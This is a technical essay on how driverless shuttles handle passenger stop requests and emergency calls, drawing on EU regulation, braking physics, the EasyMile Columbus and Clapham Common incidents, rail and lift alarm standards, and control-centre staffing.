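A passenger who gets no response will press again or start pulling at the doors. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium therefore advises immediate feedback, either by voice or through deceleration that passengers can feel. EU law requires the ADS to signal its intention to stop to both the occupants and other road users, for instance with the hazard lamps. If the shuttle slows at once, passengers who are deaf or speak another language can feel the response too. If it is going to keep rolling for a while, it should also announce where it will stop and in how many seconds, since passengers may otherwise think the button has failed. The hazard lamps should come on at the same time as the feedback to passengers, because the driver behind needs the warning while the shuttle is still slowing.

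The 2019 paper recommends that the vehicle pull into a stopping place only if one is immediately available, and otherwise stop in its path. EU law requires the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place but does not limit how far it may travel to get there.

In comments on the European Commission's 2021 draft, UITP, the international association of public transport, asked whether a passenger's request meant stopping at the next station, stopping right away even where that was inappropriate, or stopping at the safest possible place. The French shuttle maker Navya wanted definitions of the different kinds of minimal risk manoeuvre and a speed for them. Germany proposed adding "within X seconds" to the passage on the manoeuvre. The adopted text specifies the safest possible place but gives no time limit in seconds.

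The type of stop could depend on the vehicle's speed. Strauß and colleagues distinguish three emergency stops: below 15 km/h the vehicle brakes without steering, at up to 70 km/h in cities it stops in its lane along a preset path, and on faster roads it heads for the emergency lane. China's mandatory standard instead uses the severity of the fault. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* dates the standard to 30 July 2026, and it takes effect for new vehicle types in July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 4 vehicle must switch on its hazard lamps and stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how serious the failure is. This criterion is poorly suited to passenger requests, because the cabin may fill with smoke while the vehicle has no fault, leaving the ADS with only the button press to indicate urgency.

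If a vehicle can search indefinitely for a place to stop, passengers may be unable to tell whether it has refused their request. In November 2026, the British broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson described being unable to stop a Tesla Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, during a ride in Texas. Potter reports in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* that the car reached the destination and kept going, with a message that it was searching for a safe place to pull over. It passed several spots that Clarkson considered fine. He also said it ran red lights and braked for obstacles that were not there.

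The account rests on one newspaper columnist's word, and Potter quotes no reply from Tesla. He doesn't mention whether Clarkson pressed a stop control, so the case is not evidence that one failed. But a rule that requires stopping in the safest possible place, without setting a limit, would allow much the same behaviour after a stop request.

In the smoke case, the extra time in the vehicle limits how far the shuttle should drive before stopping. If it stops in path with gentle braking, it is stationary about 2.3 seconds after the brakes take hold. Driving to a lay-by 30 metres ahead and stopping there takes about 6.6 seconds. The extra four seconds or so of smoke are probably worth it, because the wheelchair user gets a kerb for the ramp and everyone stays out of the traffic. Reaching a lay-by 200 metres ahead would take over half a minute longer than stopping in path, and most people would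 rather be out of the vehicle by then.

If the search may last 20 seconds, the same as the longest postponement suggested earlier for a remote operator, the shuttle could use any stopping place within about 105 metres. The search and the postponement have to share one 20-second limit, or the total delay could reach 40 seconds. Even 20 seconds is long in thick smoke, so a second press could end the search and make the shuttle stop in path. But frightened people tend to press buttons repeatedly, so many searches would end almost as soon as they began.

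### Braking distances

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. Under EU law, a vehicle performing a minimal risk manoeuvre should aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s², although a severe failure justifies harder braking. In ordinary driving with standing or unrestrained passengers, the EU limit is 2.4 m/s² unless specific traffic rules apply, and emergencies may justify exceeding it.

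| Speed | Braking at 4.0 m/s² | Braking at 2.4 m/s² | Each second of delay adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 3.9 m in 1.4 s | 6.4 m in 2.3 s | 5.6 m |
| 40 km/h | 15.4 m in 2.8 s | 25.7 m in 4.6 s | 11.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 24.1 m in 3.5 s | 40.2 m in 5.8 s | 13.9 m |

For a slow shuttle, a quick response is worth more than hard braking. At 20 km/h, braking at the higher rate saves about 2.6 metres, while starting to brake half a second sooner after the press saves slightly more without throwing passengers forward. At 50 km/h, harder braking saves 16 metres, and the vehicle would have to react 1.2 seconds sooner to match it.

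The real distances are somewhat longer, because braking force takes time to build up. For standing or unrestrained passengers, EU law also limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 5 m/s³. At that rate the brakes need 0.48 seconds to reach 2.4 m/s², which lengthens the stop from 20 km/h to about 7.7 metres.

The 2.4 m/s² limit applies to the combined acceleration from braking and cornering, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. A shuttle turning at 20 km/h on a curve with a 15-metre radius has a sideways acceleration of about 2.1 m/s². This leaves only 1.2 m/s² for braking, so to stay within the limit the shuttle has to slow down before it turns into a lay-by.

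In margin comments on the European Commission's draft, Navya and CITA, the association of vehicle inspection bodies, both asked where the figure of 2.4 m/s² came from. The only answer was a guess that it might be a German value for buses. UITP objected that full braking was not feasible in public transport and that human bus drivers do not brake that way either.

Gentler braking shifts some of the danger to people outside. The draft made this explicit in a formula for when a vehicle had to avoid hitting someone who moved into its path. The formula assumed braking at 2.4 m/s² for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers and 6 m/s² for all others. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the first group had to avoid a collision only if the person was at least 1.32 seconds from impact, or roughly 7.3 metres away. For the second group, the threshold was 0.71 seconds, or about 4 metres. A car with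 belted passengers would therefore have had to avoid a cyclist who swerved in five metres ahead, but a shuttle with standing passengers would not. The Netherlands remarked that shuttles in its own experiments often had little warning, especially of jaywalking pedestrians.

### Why harder braking can injure passengers

On 20 February 2020, a shuttle made by EasyMile pulled away from a stop in Columbus, Ohio, and braked abruptly at about 11 km/h. Duncan (2020), in *EasyMile autonomous shuttles barred from carrying passengers*, describes onboard footage in which the attendant loses his footing while chatting with two passengers and flies across the cabin. A 44-year-old woman fell from her seat and went to hospital with minor injuries. Digital Trends' *Self-driving shuttle services halted after sudden stop causes injury* mentions a similar stop during an EasyMile trial in Utah the year before,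 after which an elderly man needed treatment.

The US regulator NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states, citing safety issues with "both vehicle technology and operations" (Insurance Journal, 2020). The shuttles could still run without passengers. In its letter to the operators, which Duncan quotes, NHTSA wrote that carrying passengers "may present an unacceptable safety risk".

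A review then found that an internal safety mechanism had triggered the brakes as the shuttle pulled away, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). EasyMile called the stop the safest response and argued that trams and underground trains brake more abruptly. Even if they do, a passenger on a small bus has no reason to expect such a stop. Because the stop was automatic, the case is evidence about braking rather than passengers' buttons, but a button that triggers the same kind of stop would have the same effect on the people inside.

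Simple mechanics explains why braking is dangerous even at low speeds. An adult standing facing forwards, with a centre of mass one metre above the floor and 12 centimetres behind the toes, starts to topple once the deceleration exceeds 0.12 times gravity, or about 1.2 m/s², unless they take a step or hold on. Both EU values are well above this. Someone sitting on a smooth seat with their feet off the floor starts to slide at about 3.9 m/s², assuming a friction coefficient of about 0.4. The body measurements and friction coefficient are only plausible guesses, but they suggest that 2.4 m/s² is tolerable for people who are holding on and that 4.0 m/s² can unseat an unbelted passenger. Braking to a stop from 11 km/h at 4.0 m/s² takes 0.8 seconds, which leaves little time to grab a rail.

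The traffic behind the shuttle is another reason to limit how hard it brakes. Suppose a car follows the shuttle at 20 km/h, seven metres back, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the shuttle brakes at 4.0 m/s², the car just touches it. At 2.4 m/s², the car stops with 2.5 metres to spare.

EasyMile's remedies mostly concerned the passengers. Knight's *NHTSA OKs EasyMile's Resumption of U.S. Passenger Operations* reports that the company had to add seat belts, signs and audio reminders about how to sit. WCBE's *Feds Allow Autonomous Shuttle Firm To Restart Operations* (2020) lists software updates among the six corrective actions. The plan also brought guidelines for all autonomous shuttles imported into the United States, according to EasyMile's *Low Speed Emergency Stop for Safety Triggers Partial US Suspension*. Seat belts allow firmer braking only for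 passengers who sit down and fasten them, and those passengers must unfasten them before they can leave a smoky cabin.

For a passenger's stop request, the gentler braking rate is the better default on a slow shuttle. At 20 km/h it adds 0.9 seconds to the stop, which matters little in a fire or a seizure. The delay would matter if the shuttle were about to hit a cyclist, but the button is a poor defence against collisions at any braking rate. If a passenger needs 1.5 seconds to see the danger and reach the button, the shuttle has already travelled 8.3 metres. The ADS can still brake harder if it detects an obstacle during the stop.

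### When the computer has failed

How the request reaches the brakes determines whether the button still works when the driving computer fails. In a purely software design, pressing the button sends a message to the ADS, which plans a path and commands the brakes, so the message has no effect if the computer freezes. This design suits the EU rule and the 2019 industry paper, both of which call for the vehicle to choose where it stops.

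A hard-wired stop bypasses the computer, so it works even if the software fails. In its simplest form, an electrical loop runs through the button, and the current in it keeps the brakes off. Pressing the button breaks the loop, which cuts power to the motors and lets springs apply the brakes. But the circuit has no way to find a safe stopping place, such as a lay-by, and would stop the shuttle even on a level crossing.

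The Continental prototype falls between the two. Two control units read each emergency button, and the circuit normally carries 8 volts. Strauß and colleagues explain that the vehicle makes an emergency stop if the voltage drops below 5 volts or rises above 11, so a short circuit can't silently disable the button. Other layers react to faults before anyone presses a button. If the main computer sends faulty commands, a separate control unit overrides them and orders the vehicle to brake and steer straight. If that unit also fails, the brake system stops the vehicle on its own.

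| Event | Software request | Monitored circuit with separate control units | Loop that holds the brakes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driving computer freezes | No response, unless another unit notices the fault | The vehicle stops in its lane | The brakes go on when a passenger presses the button |
| A wire to the button breaks | The request may be lost without anyone knowing | The vehicle stops | The vehicle stops |
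| All control units lose power | No response | It depends on how the brakes behave without power | The brakes go on |
| A better stopping place is nearby | The vehicle can drive to it | The vehicle follows a preset path at most | The vehicle stops where it is |
| Passengers are standing | Braking can be gentle | Braking can be gentle | Braking is gentle only if the mechanism limits its force |

The prototype also has a second brake system, which must be able to brake harder than the shuttle does in normal use, because if the main brakes fail during a stop, the shuttle loses some of its remaining stopping distance before it detects the failure. Strauß and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that normally brakes at up to 3.5 m/s² and needs at least 5 m/s² in reserve. At 20 km/h, that margin makes up for a delay of about 0.24 seconds. Braking at 5 m/s² exceeds the EU's 4.0 m/s² limit, but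 the exception for severe failures would cover it. The backup also needs regular self-tests, since a fault in a rarely used system can go unnoticed until the system is needed.

A passenger's stop button is needed mainly for faults that the vehicle does not detect, such as an ADS driving towards a canal. The computer then appears to be working normally, and it may even acknowledge the request but keep searching for a safe place to stop. A combined design would handle this better than either pure type. Pressing the button would send a request to the ADS and start an independent timer. If the ADS had not begun to slow the vehicle within half a second, or had not stopped it by the end of the search limit, the separate circuit would apply the brakes at a moderate rate. If the ADS did not respond, a shuttle moving at 20 km/h would travel about nine metres after the press.

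A serious objection to adding such circuits is that they will sometimes stop the vehicle needlessly, because of a loose connector or a badly set threshold. A needless stop can put someone in hospital, as happened in Columbus. Designers usually call a circuit fail-safe if it stops the machine when a wire breaks, but on a bus with standing passengers, the stop is safe only if it is gentle. Continental's engineers partly made this distinction in their prototype, which stops softly when electrical readings don't match and moderately when it loses one traction battery.

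### Holding still and alerting the control centre

A stopped shuttle can still roll if its brakes release. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends that a vehicle expected to stand for an indefinite time be able to hold its position without power. This matters particularly in a fire, when the battery may fail or a rescue crew may disconnect it. On a 5% slope, a shuttle whose brakes released would roll about six metres in the first five seconds, perhaps while a wheelchair user was halfway down the ramp.

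Electric motors are unsuitable for bringing a shuttle to a safe standstill. Strauß and colleagues note that a control fault in motor braking could make a vehicle speed up or run backwards, and they use hydraulic brakes to stop their prototype. Hydraulic pressure can leak away, so a parking brake that locks mechanically is safer for a long wait. The hazard lamps, cabin lights and voice link still need electricity, which should come from a battery separate from the drive battery and ideally far from it.

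After a stop in path, the vehicle could also warn passengers that other vehicles may be passing close by, as the 2019 paper suggests. In the smoke case, the warning has to indicate which side is safer without persuading passengers to stay in the smoke.

The control centre should get a message the moment the button is pressed, so that a remote operator has a few seconds to look at the cabin before the doors open. The European Commission's regulation requires the ADS to warn the operator when it reaches the limits of its operational design domain and to signal major failures, but does not require it to report a stop that a passenger requested. A shuttle could therefore comply with the regulation and still stand in the road with eight people aboard, without the control centre knowing, until one of them used the call button. Manufacturers can prevent this by having the stop request automatically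 open the call and send the shuttle's position, the time of the press, and whether the shuttle is stopping in its lane. The shuttle must not wait for a reply before braking, because the connection may be down.

### Release and cancellation

The 2019 industry paper suggests that a vehicle stopped by a passenger stay put until, for example, the fleet operator authorises it to resume. The European Commission's draft went further and would have required an attendant or remote operator to confirm that the cause was gone before the vehicle could leave the minimal risk condition. A self-check by the ADS alone can satisfy the adopted rule, so the draft was better for a shuttle without an attendant.

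Releasing a stopped shuttle can go wrong even when a person makes the decision. In Columbus, the attendant restarted the shuttle to get it out of the road, while the passenger protested that it had just thrown her out of her seat and asked why they were moving. He had a good reason, since a stationary bus in a traffic lane is a hazard, but she had been hurt and the cause of the braking was still unknown. Before releasing a shuttle, a remote operator should find out whether anyone is injured, make sure the doors are shut and passengers are sitting or holding on, and tell them that it is about to move. If the cause of the braking is still unclear, the passengers should get out first.

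Whether passengers should be able to cancel a stop they have started is an open question. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium left the question to further research because the stop itself might endanger the passengers or other road users. No such power appears in EU law. The best argument for it is that a passenger might press the button by accident on a fast road, where stopping in a live lane could be the most dangerous event of the trip. A passenger who has leaned on the button knows at once that it was a mistake, while a remote operator may take 15 seconds to find out.

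A shared shuttle can't determine whether the person cancelling a stop request is the one who made it. An attacker could cancel a victim's request, and so could a commuter in a hurry who assumes that smoke in the cabin is from a vape. Passengers would also have hardly any time to cancel, because a stop in path from 20 km/h takes only two or three seconds. If they can't cancel an accidental press, they have a short wait while a remote operator checks the cabin. That delay is acceptable at 20 km/h, so a slow shuttle can do without a cancel button. The case for one is much stronger in a robotaxi carrying a single passenger at 50 km/h, where the passenger could change their mind while the vehicle searches for a stopping place.

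## Passenger alarms in trains, driverless metros and lifts

Under EU rules, train passengers cannot cancel an alarm they have pulled, and only the crew can reset it. Whether the train stops at once depends on where it is.

### Trains

The EU's technical specification for locomotives and passenger rolling stock, in the consolidated version on EUR-Lex (2025), describes the passenger alarm as a way for anyone on board to warn the driver of a potential danger. If the train is standing at a platform or pulling away from one, the alarm applies the brakes directly, and the driver can't release them until the train has stopped. Anywhere else, the alarm first alerts the driver, and the train brakes automatically unless the driver acknowledges the alarm within ten seconds, plus or minus one. The driver can also override this braking after it has begun.

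A passenger alarm brakes a train immediately at a platform because someone may be caught in a door. RAIB's *Serious accident at Clapham South tube station* (2016) describes how a London Underground train's doors closed on a woman's coat. The train dragged her along the platform, and she fell beneath it. Ten seconds would be far too long in such a case. The EU specification therefore treats an alarm that fails to stop a departing train as a fault that could kill someone.

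A train counts as departing from the moment its doors lock until part of it has left the platform. OTIF (2026), the intergovernmental organisation for international rail traffic, lists several ways for the train to detect that this period is over. For example, it may detect that it has travelled about 100 metres or that more than ten seconds have passed since it started moving.

CEN's *Railway applications* (2022), the European standard for alarms on mainline trains, aims to let the driver keep the train moving or stop it at a safe location when a passenger raises an alarm away from a platform. In a tunnel or on a bridge, passengers may have no safe way out and rescue crews may have trouble reaching them. Even on open track, passengers may climb down among live rails and moving trains. RAIB's *Passengers self-detraining at North Pole Junction* describes a train carrying 500 to 600 people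 that became stranded in west London in July 2019. As conditions inside worsened, about 30 passengers opened the doors and got down onto a railway that was still live. No alarm caused that stop, but an alarm that halted a train in the same place would have exposed passengers to the same danger.

Passengers also can't judge where a train will stop. At 160 km/h, a train covers 444 metres in the ten seconds the driver has to respond. OTIF's guide limits average braking to 2.5 m/s², so the train needs at least another 395 metres to stop. Someone who pulls the alarm in open country could therefore halt the train in a tunnel more than 800 metres ahead.

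The driver's power to delay the stop depends on the alarm reaching the cab. If the part of the system that alerts the driver has failed or staff have switched it off, the alarm applies the brakes immediately, even between stations. The driver can still override the brakes.

### A train half out of the station

*Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common London Underground* (2024), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), shows how stopping a train immediately after a passenger alarm can make matters worse. On the Northern line trains involved, an alarm applies the emergency brake if any part of the train is beside a platform. Otherwise, the train continues automatically to the next station, where more help is available.

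On 5 May 2023, smoke and a burning smell entered a train as it stood at Clapham Common. Seconds after it set off, a passenger pulled the alarm. The train stopped after about 35 metres, with two of its six cars in the tunnel and four at the platform. The driver couldn't open the doors at the platform without also opening some in the tunnel, so all of them stayed shut.

The driver tried to speak to the passengers through the alarm's intercom but couldn't understand them over the noise. A call to the line's controller went unanswered because the controller was dealing with another incident. The driver concluded that the smell was probably "brake dust", staff shorthand for a common, harmless nuisance, and made no announcement to the train for about four and a half minutes.

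A station employee reached the platform within about two minutes and could have opened the doors from outside. The rule book allowed staff to do this in an emergency without asking permission, but the employee apparently didn't know that and repeatedly radioed a manager, who was busy closing the station gates. Meanwhile, passengers began climbing out between the cars, and people on the platform and inside the train broke windows. About 100 of the roughly 500 passengers had got out by themselves before staff took control. A few reported minor injuries.

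There was no fire. Engineers found organic debris and grinding paste on equipment that turns braking energy into heat, and concluded that these had probably caused the smell and possibly the smoke. The false alarm still put passengers in danger. They could have fallen between the cars or, if another train had not been standing on the far side of the narrow platform, onto the opposite track. The train behind, with 500 to 600 people aboard, was without power for about forty minutes.

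If the passenger had pulled the alarm before the train moved, every car would have been at the platform. If the whole train had entered the tunnel, it would have continued to Clapham North, where the doors could have opened normally. Instead, under the rule that protects someone caught in a door, the train stopped with only some of its cars at the platform, which was awkward for everyone else. The EU's mainline rule would probably also have stopped the train, since it had moved only 35 metres.

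This is at most a weak argument against immediate braking, because neither the driver nor the train's systems could distinguish an alarm about smoke from one about a trapped coat. RAIB attributed the escape mainly to the closed doors, the lack of information and the absence of visible help. It made three recommendations, on training, learning from past incidents and risk assessment, and did not recommend that London Underground change the automatic braking.

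A similar incident had happened on London Underground at Holland Park in 2013, when about 13 passengers climbed out between the cars of a train that had stopped partly in the station. London Underground added the incident to its drivers' refresher training, but dropped it in 2016 when it cut that training from four days to one. The Clapham Common driver, who qualified later, had never heard of it. In April 2025 the recommendation on learning from past incidents was closed, but those on training and risk assessment were still open, according to *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2025), a letter from the British rail regulator.

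### How often passengers raise the alarm

RAIB's investigation provides some evidence of how common unfounded worries are, but no rate of alarm use. Station staff told investigators that passengers reported smoke or a burning smell at Clapham Common every week, and that other Northern line stations often had similar reports. Staff usually investigated these as suspected fires and often found none. The reports came from one dusty line, and some were made to staff without using an alarm. A shuttle operator can't use them to predict how many stop requests it will get or what share will be unfounded.

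London Underground's risk model estimated the danger of passengers evacuating themselves only for confirmed train fires, which are rare. RAIB pointed out that this underestimates the risk, since people also flee when they mistakenly believe there is a fire. A shuttle operator's risk model would have the same flaw if it counted only genuine emergencies.

### Driverless metros

IEC's *Railway applications* (2009), the international safety standard for automated urban guided transport, covers trains that run on their own track without a driver or any other staff, and is meant to make up for the missing driver. IEC lists an emergency stop demand and an emergency call device under separate headings among the onboard safeguards, along with video surveillance, loudspeakers, and fire and smoke detection. Under the advice for driverless road vehicles described earlier, either a stop function or a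 call function is enough.

iTeh Standards' *Railway applications* presents the 2020 text of a newer European standard for the alarm itself, covering metros, trams and light rail with or without a driver. On a driverless line, the alarm goes to the control centre, and passengers must have a microphone and loudspeaker beside it. The system should be able to stop the train "according to the operational rules", let it keep moving under certain conditions, or stop it at a safe location. Each transport operator writes its own operational rules, so the same alarm may have different effects in different cities.

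The two European standards also differ on what happens if nobody answers an alarm. An automatic stop is a stated aim of the mainline standard but not of the urban one, although the urban standard's detailed braking rules may provide for it. The response to an unanswered alarm matters more without a driver, because a controller may have several trains to watch and can't look out of the window.

Northern line trains have a driver in the cab, but a computer drives them between stations. After an alarm in the tunnel, the computer takes the train on to the next platform without waiting for anyone's decision. The driver answers the passengers, and the control centre can speak to them directly only if the driver fails to respond to a device that checks the driver is alert. On a driverless line, the controller would have to answer the passengers instead, and at Clapham Common the controller was already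 busy when the driver called.

The urban standard also prevents the control centre from switching off a passenger alarm remotely, so someone has to do it on board. This is inconvenient when a handle is broken or a passenger keeps pulling it, but it stops controllers from silencing alarms because they are tired of false ones. Shuttles should have the same protection. If a button is faulty, the transport operator can take the vehicle out of service.

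### Lifts

The car industry often compares automated vehicles with lifts. In 2020 Edward Straub, executive director of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, told the American National Standards Institute that people understand they don't control a lift but can stop it and ask for help in an emergency. He said riding in an automated vehicle "should be no different".

The comparison works best for calls for help. According to 2N's *European elevator norms EN*, the European standard EN 81-28 requires an alarm that opens a two-way voice connection between the lift car and a rescue service. Avire, which makes such alarms, says that a yellow symbol stays lit while the alarm is active and a green one shows that someone is on the line. The yellow light goes out only when the rescue service or a technician has reported that the passengers are free. Until then, the rescue company can dial in and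 hear people in the lift, so the light also warns them that others may be listening. A shuttle could use almost the same arrangement, which would help deaf passengers in particular.

Designing Buildings' *Lift Standards* mentions an additional emergency stop switch in the pit under the lift to protect service staff. Older lifts may also have a stop switch for passengers in the car, but many newer ones seem to have only the alarm. There is good reason to leave the switch out, because a lift that stops between floors traps everyone inside, whereas passengers can get out of a shuttle that stops beside a kerb.

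Lift passengers also need a stop switch less. A lift travelling at one metre per second passes a floor about every three seconds, so somebody who feels unwell can press the button for the next one. The alarm is mainly for people whose lift has already stopped. Shuttle passengers may need the call button while the vehicle is still carrying them away from help, so a manufacturer can't use lifts to justify offering only a call button.

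### What a shuttle can take over

Driving on to the next station suits a shuttle badly. A train does so because the next station has staff, exits and a platform level with its doors, whereas a shuttle's next stop may be only a sign on a pole. Stops on Seoul's Cheonggye A01 loop are about 436 metres apart on average, which means up to 79 seconds of driving at 20 km/h. A shuttle can usually find a kerb much sooner, and it can stop gently within a few metres. The railway's reasons for continuing apply mainly where the road resembles a railway, as in a tunnel.

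A train driver's power to override the alarm is also hard to transfer to a remote operator. The driver is on the train, shares the danger of a fire, and generally knows the line ahead. A remote operator is safe in an office, which is another reason to limit how long they can postpone a stop, even though the train driver has no such limit.

The rule for departing trains applies very well to shuttles. A shuttle that accelerates at 1 m/s² to 20 km/h covers about 40 metres in its first ten seconds. During that time, a stop request should stop it immediately, because someone's coat or bag may be caught in the door. The shuttle should not search for a better place to stop, and the remote operator should not be able to postpone the stop. The braking can still be gentle, since a shuttle travelling at 11 km/h, the speed in the Columbus accident, stops in about two metres when braking at 2.4 m/s².

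Shuttles can also adopt the principle that an alarm should stop the vehicle immediately if nobody can receive it. When the connection to the control centre is down, only a hazard such as a level crossing should delay the stop.

Shuttle alarms can follow the mainline standard for feedback, which requires a response at the alarm within one second. The handle stays in the pulled position, a light flashes and a sound starts. When the driver acknowledges the alarm, the sound stops and the light becomes steady. With the same signals, a shuttle passenger could tell whether a person had seen the request or the vehicle had only registered it. Under London Underground's guidance, passengers should also get an explanation within 30 seconds when a train stops between stations, which would have helped at Clapham Common. A shuttle can play a recorded message at once, but the recording can't explain a specific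 problem such as the smoke in that incident.

Trains are a less useful guide to handling repeated alarms. Once a driver has acknowledged the first alarm, the system automatically acknowledges any others until the crew resets them all. This spares the driver a stream of warnings but can hide useful information. At Clapham Common, passengers pulled alarms in several cars, and the driver, still trying to reach the controller, did not speak to those who pulled the later ones. In a shuttle, a press on a second button is better evidence of a serious problem than another press on the first, because it more likely comes from a different person. The vehicle could respond to it by ending the search and stopping in path. This would reduce the problem of one frightened passenger pressing repeatedly, although in a cabin for eight, one person may be able to reach both buttons.

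The urban rail standard also requires the part of the alarm that requests braking to fail less than once in 100,000 hours, and driverless trains may have to meet a stricter limit. For 100 shuttles that each run 16 hours a day, one failure per 100,000 hours would still mean a failure about every two months. The shuttle should therefore monitor the button's circuit, as the Continental prototype does, and not start a trip if the circuit has failed.

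## Asking for information and calling for help

When a conventional bus stops because of smoke, passengers look to the driver, who can tell them to get out or explain that a heater has burnt out. On a driverless shuttle, they have to get this information from a loudspeaker, a screen or someone in the control centre.

### Announcements that nobody has to ask for

The European Commission's regulation includes a general duty to inform occupants about safety hazards. When the ADS detects a major failure, it must also immediately signal the failure and its effect on the vehicle's operation to the occupants and the remote operator. A smoking phone in somebody's bag is not a failure of the vehicle, so only the general duty covers it. The regulation does not require that passengers be told why the shuttle has stopped, whether to stay seated or who knows about the problem.

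Manufacturers must also write an operating manual that includes instructions for occupants in case of failures. They must make it available to the vehicle's owner, the transport operator, its staff and the authorities, but they don't have to make it available to passengers. Passengers get the instructions only if the transport operator puts them on signs or screens or in recordings.

A gentle stop from 20 km/h takes two or three seconds, which is enough time to announce "Stopping, hold on" and little else. Once the shuttle has stopped, the announcement has to explain that a passenger pressed the emergency button, whether to stay seated or get ready to leave on the right, and that the control centre is on the line. This last message must not play until someone at the control centre has answered. Announcing help too early can do more harm than silence, since passengers who believe the message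 have no reason to call the fire service themselves.

Eight strangers may also each assume that someone else has acted. *Expectations of Emergency Communication Systems in Autonomous Bus Shuttles* (Mayas, Sheibani and Hirth, 2024) cites a 2020 study by Alexander Mirnig and colleagues, which recommended overcoming this diffusion of responsibility with clear, concise instructions about the specific incident, audible and visible to passengers. Mirnig was a researcher at the University of Salzburg, a partner in the Digibus project, which began testing an automated shuttle in Austria in 2018. According to Salzburg Research's *Game Changers Need Efficient Communication*, the partners added touch monitors with travel information, a direct link to a control centre and technology that suppresses background noise. Noise suppression would have helped the train driver at Clapham Common, who couldn't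 understand passengers over the intercom. Salzburg Research gives no measurements of how well the equipment worked.

*Safety and Security Perception in Shared Autonomous Shuttles* (Bolzmacher, Panëels and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an interface that combines sound and pictures, first in an online survey of 66 people and then in a preliminary field study with 12. Participants preferred short messages that fitted the situation, and judged brief cues for more than one sense the most effective way to announce manoeuvres, degraded operation and emergencies. The samples are too small to settle details. If half the participants prefer a design, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way in the survey and about 28 in the field study. Still, the result agrees with the advice from Salzburg.

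Warnings can also frighten people. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Anxiety about Using Robo-taxis*, drove volunteers through central Seoul in a car that the volunteers believed was driving itself. A partition hid the human driver. In the first round, 21 people pressed a clicker whenever they felt anxious. During the ride, a display warned of an accident ahead and offered buttons to stop the car or phone the control tower. This warning ranked sixth among the causes of anxiety, ahead of the car's speed and other people's reckless driving. The researchers had staged it to provoke anxiety, so its ranking is unsurprising, but it is still a reason to follow any warning quickly with an instruction or a human voice.

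### The emergency call, step by step

MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-pooling company, has been testing automated vehicles in Germany with safety drivers on board. Each seat has two buttons above it. One has a phone icon and connects the passenger to the control centre for urgent questions or support. The other is red, is labelled "SOS/Stop" and is for emergencies. MOIA warns that passengers may be excluded from the trial for repeated unnecessary use of the phone button or any misuse of the red one.

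Having two buttons lets the control centre prioritise emergencies over questions about the route before anyone speaks. But passengers must judge how serious their problem is, and someone who feels faint may choose the less urgent button for fear of exclusion. The red button's label is also ambiguous. MOIA's instructions to riders describe an immediate connection to the control centre but do not mention whether the vehicle also stops.

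Waymo, a sister company of Google, divides the controls in its robotaxis by function. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, riders tap "Support" to reach a person and "Pull over" to end the ride early. Passengers usually know whether they want to stop or to talk better than they know how serious the problem is. Dividing the controls by function is therefore better for a shuttle than dividing them by severity, provided that the stop button also opens a call.

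In the smoke case, pressing the button should first send a short data message giving the shuttle's number, position, direction, speed and door status, and which button the passenger used. A message this short can get through a mobile connection too weak for speech or video. The voice line should open next, followed by the cameras. The shuttle has to keep updating its position until it stops, because at 20 km/h a position that is 30 seconds old is wrong by 167 metres.

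The camera picture matters because control centre staff may not have seen the problem a passenger is calling about. MOIA's staff connect briefly to the cabin cameras at each departure and arrival to check that everyone is seated and belted, the doors are secure and bags are safely stowed, and the vehicle may leave only with their approval. Between stops, they monitor data such as speed, seat belts, battery level and cabin temperature. A smouldering phone would fill the cabin with smoke long before it noticeably warmed the air, so a call between stops must connect staff to the cameras automatically.

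The remote operator then has to work out whether the call involves need, danger or emergency. It is usually enough to ask two or three questions about what is happening, whether anyone is hurt or unable to move, and whether there are flames. If the answers are unclear, the operator should assume the more serious class, because sending an unneeded fire engine does less harm than sending a needed one five minutes late.

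It is hard to tell whether a silent passenger is asleep or unconscious, because the two look much the same on camera. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who dozed off on his way home and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right. The operator can speak to the passenger, raise the volume and ask others in the cabin to touch the passenger's shoulder. If the passenger still doesn't react, the operator should treat the case as a medical emergency.

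Emergency calls usually go to the dispatcher responsible for the caller's location, so a control centre that dials 112 from another city may reach the wrong one. The centre therefore needs direct numbers for the emergency services in every area where its shuttles run. In the smoke case, the operator should tell the dispatcher the street and side of the road, that eight people are on board, including a wheelchair user and a child travelling alone, and that the vehicle has a traction battery. The operator should stay on the line with both the passengers and the dispatcher, since the smoke may thicken before the fire engine arrives.

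The seven passengers who did not press the button also need to know what is happening. If the conversation plays over the cabin loudspeaker, they can follow it and correct mistakes about, for example, which end of the cabin the smoke is coming from. After the call, the operator can repeat that the fire service is coming and what to do until it arrives. In a robbery, the robber would learn from the same announcement that somebody has called for help.

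### When nobody answers

EU law requires a means of calling the remote operator but sets no deadline for answering. Suppose 100 shuttles each generate one call every ten hours and calls last six minutes on average. An average of one call is then in progress at any time. Under Erlang C, the standard queueing formula for call centres, a caller finds all operators busy 33% of the time with two operators, 9% with three and 2% with four.

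Giving emergencies priority helps more than adding staff. Suppose one call in fifty is an emergency and lasts half an hour, and emergency calls can interrupt support calls. With two operators, only about one emergency call in 200 will come when both are busy with other emergencies. These call rates are invented, and the formula assumes that calls are independent. A thunderstorm or a failed software update can stop dozens of shuttles within a minute, and then almost no affordable number of operators is enough. The control centre therefore needs an arrangement with a second centre, or a rule that an emergency call unanswered after, say, 20 seconds goes to the emergency services with the shuttle's position.

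The shuttle should exchange a test signal with the control centre every few seconds, so that it detects a lost connection before anyone needs to call. If the connection is lost, passengers who press the button should learn immediately that the line is dead. They can still call 112 on their own phones, possibly over a different network, but they may not know where they are. A screen could show the street name and the shuttle's number in large type for them to read out. A printed sign with the shuttle's number and the emergency number would still work if the screen froze, as the screen on the Goyang bus did.

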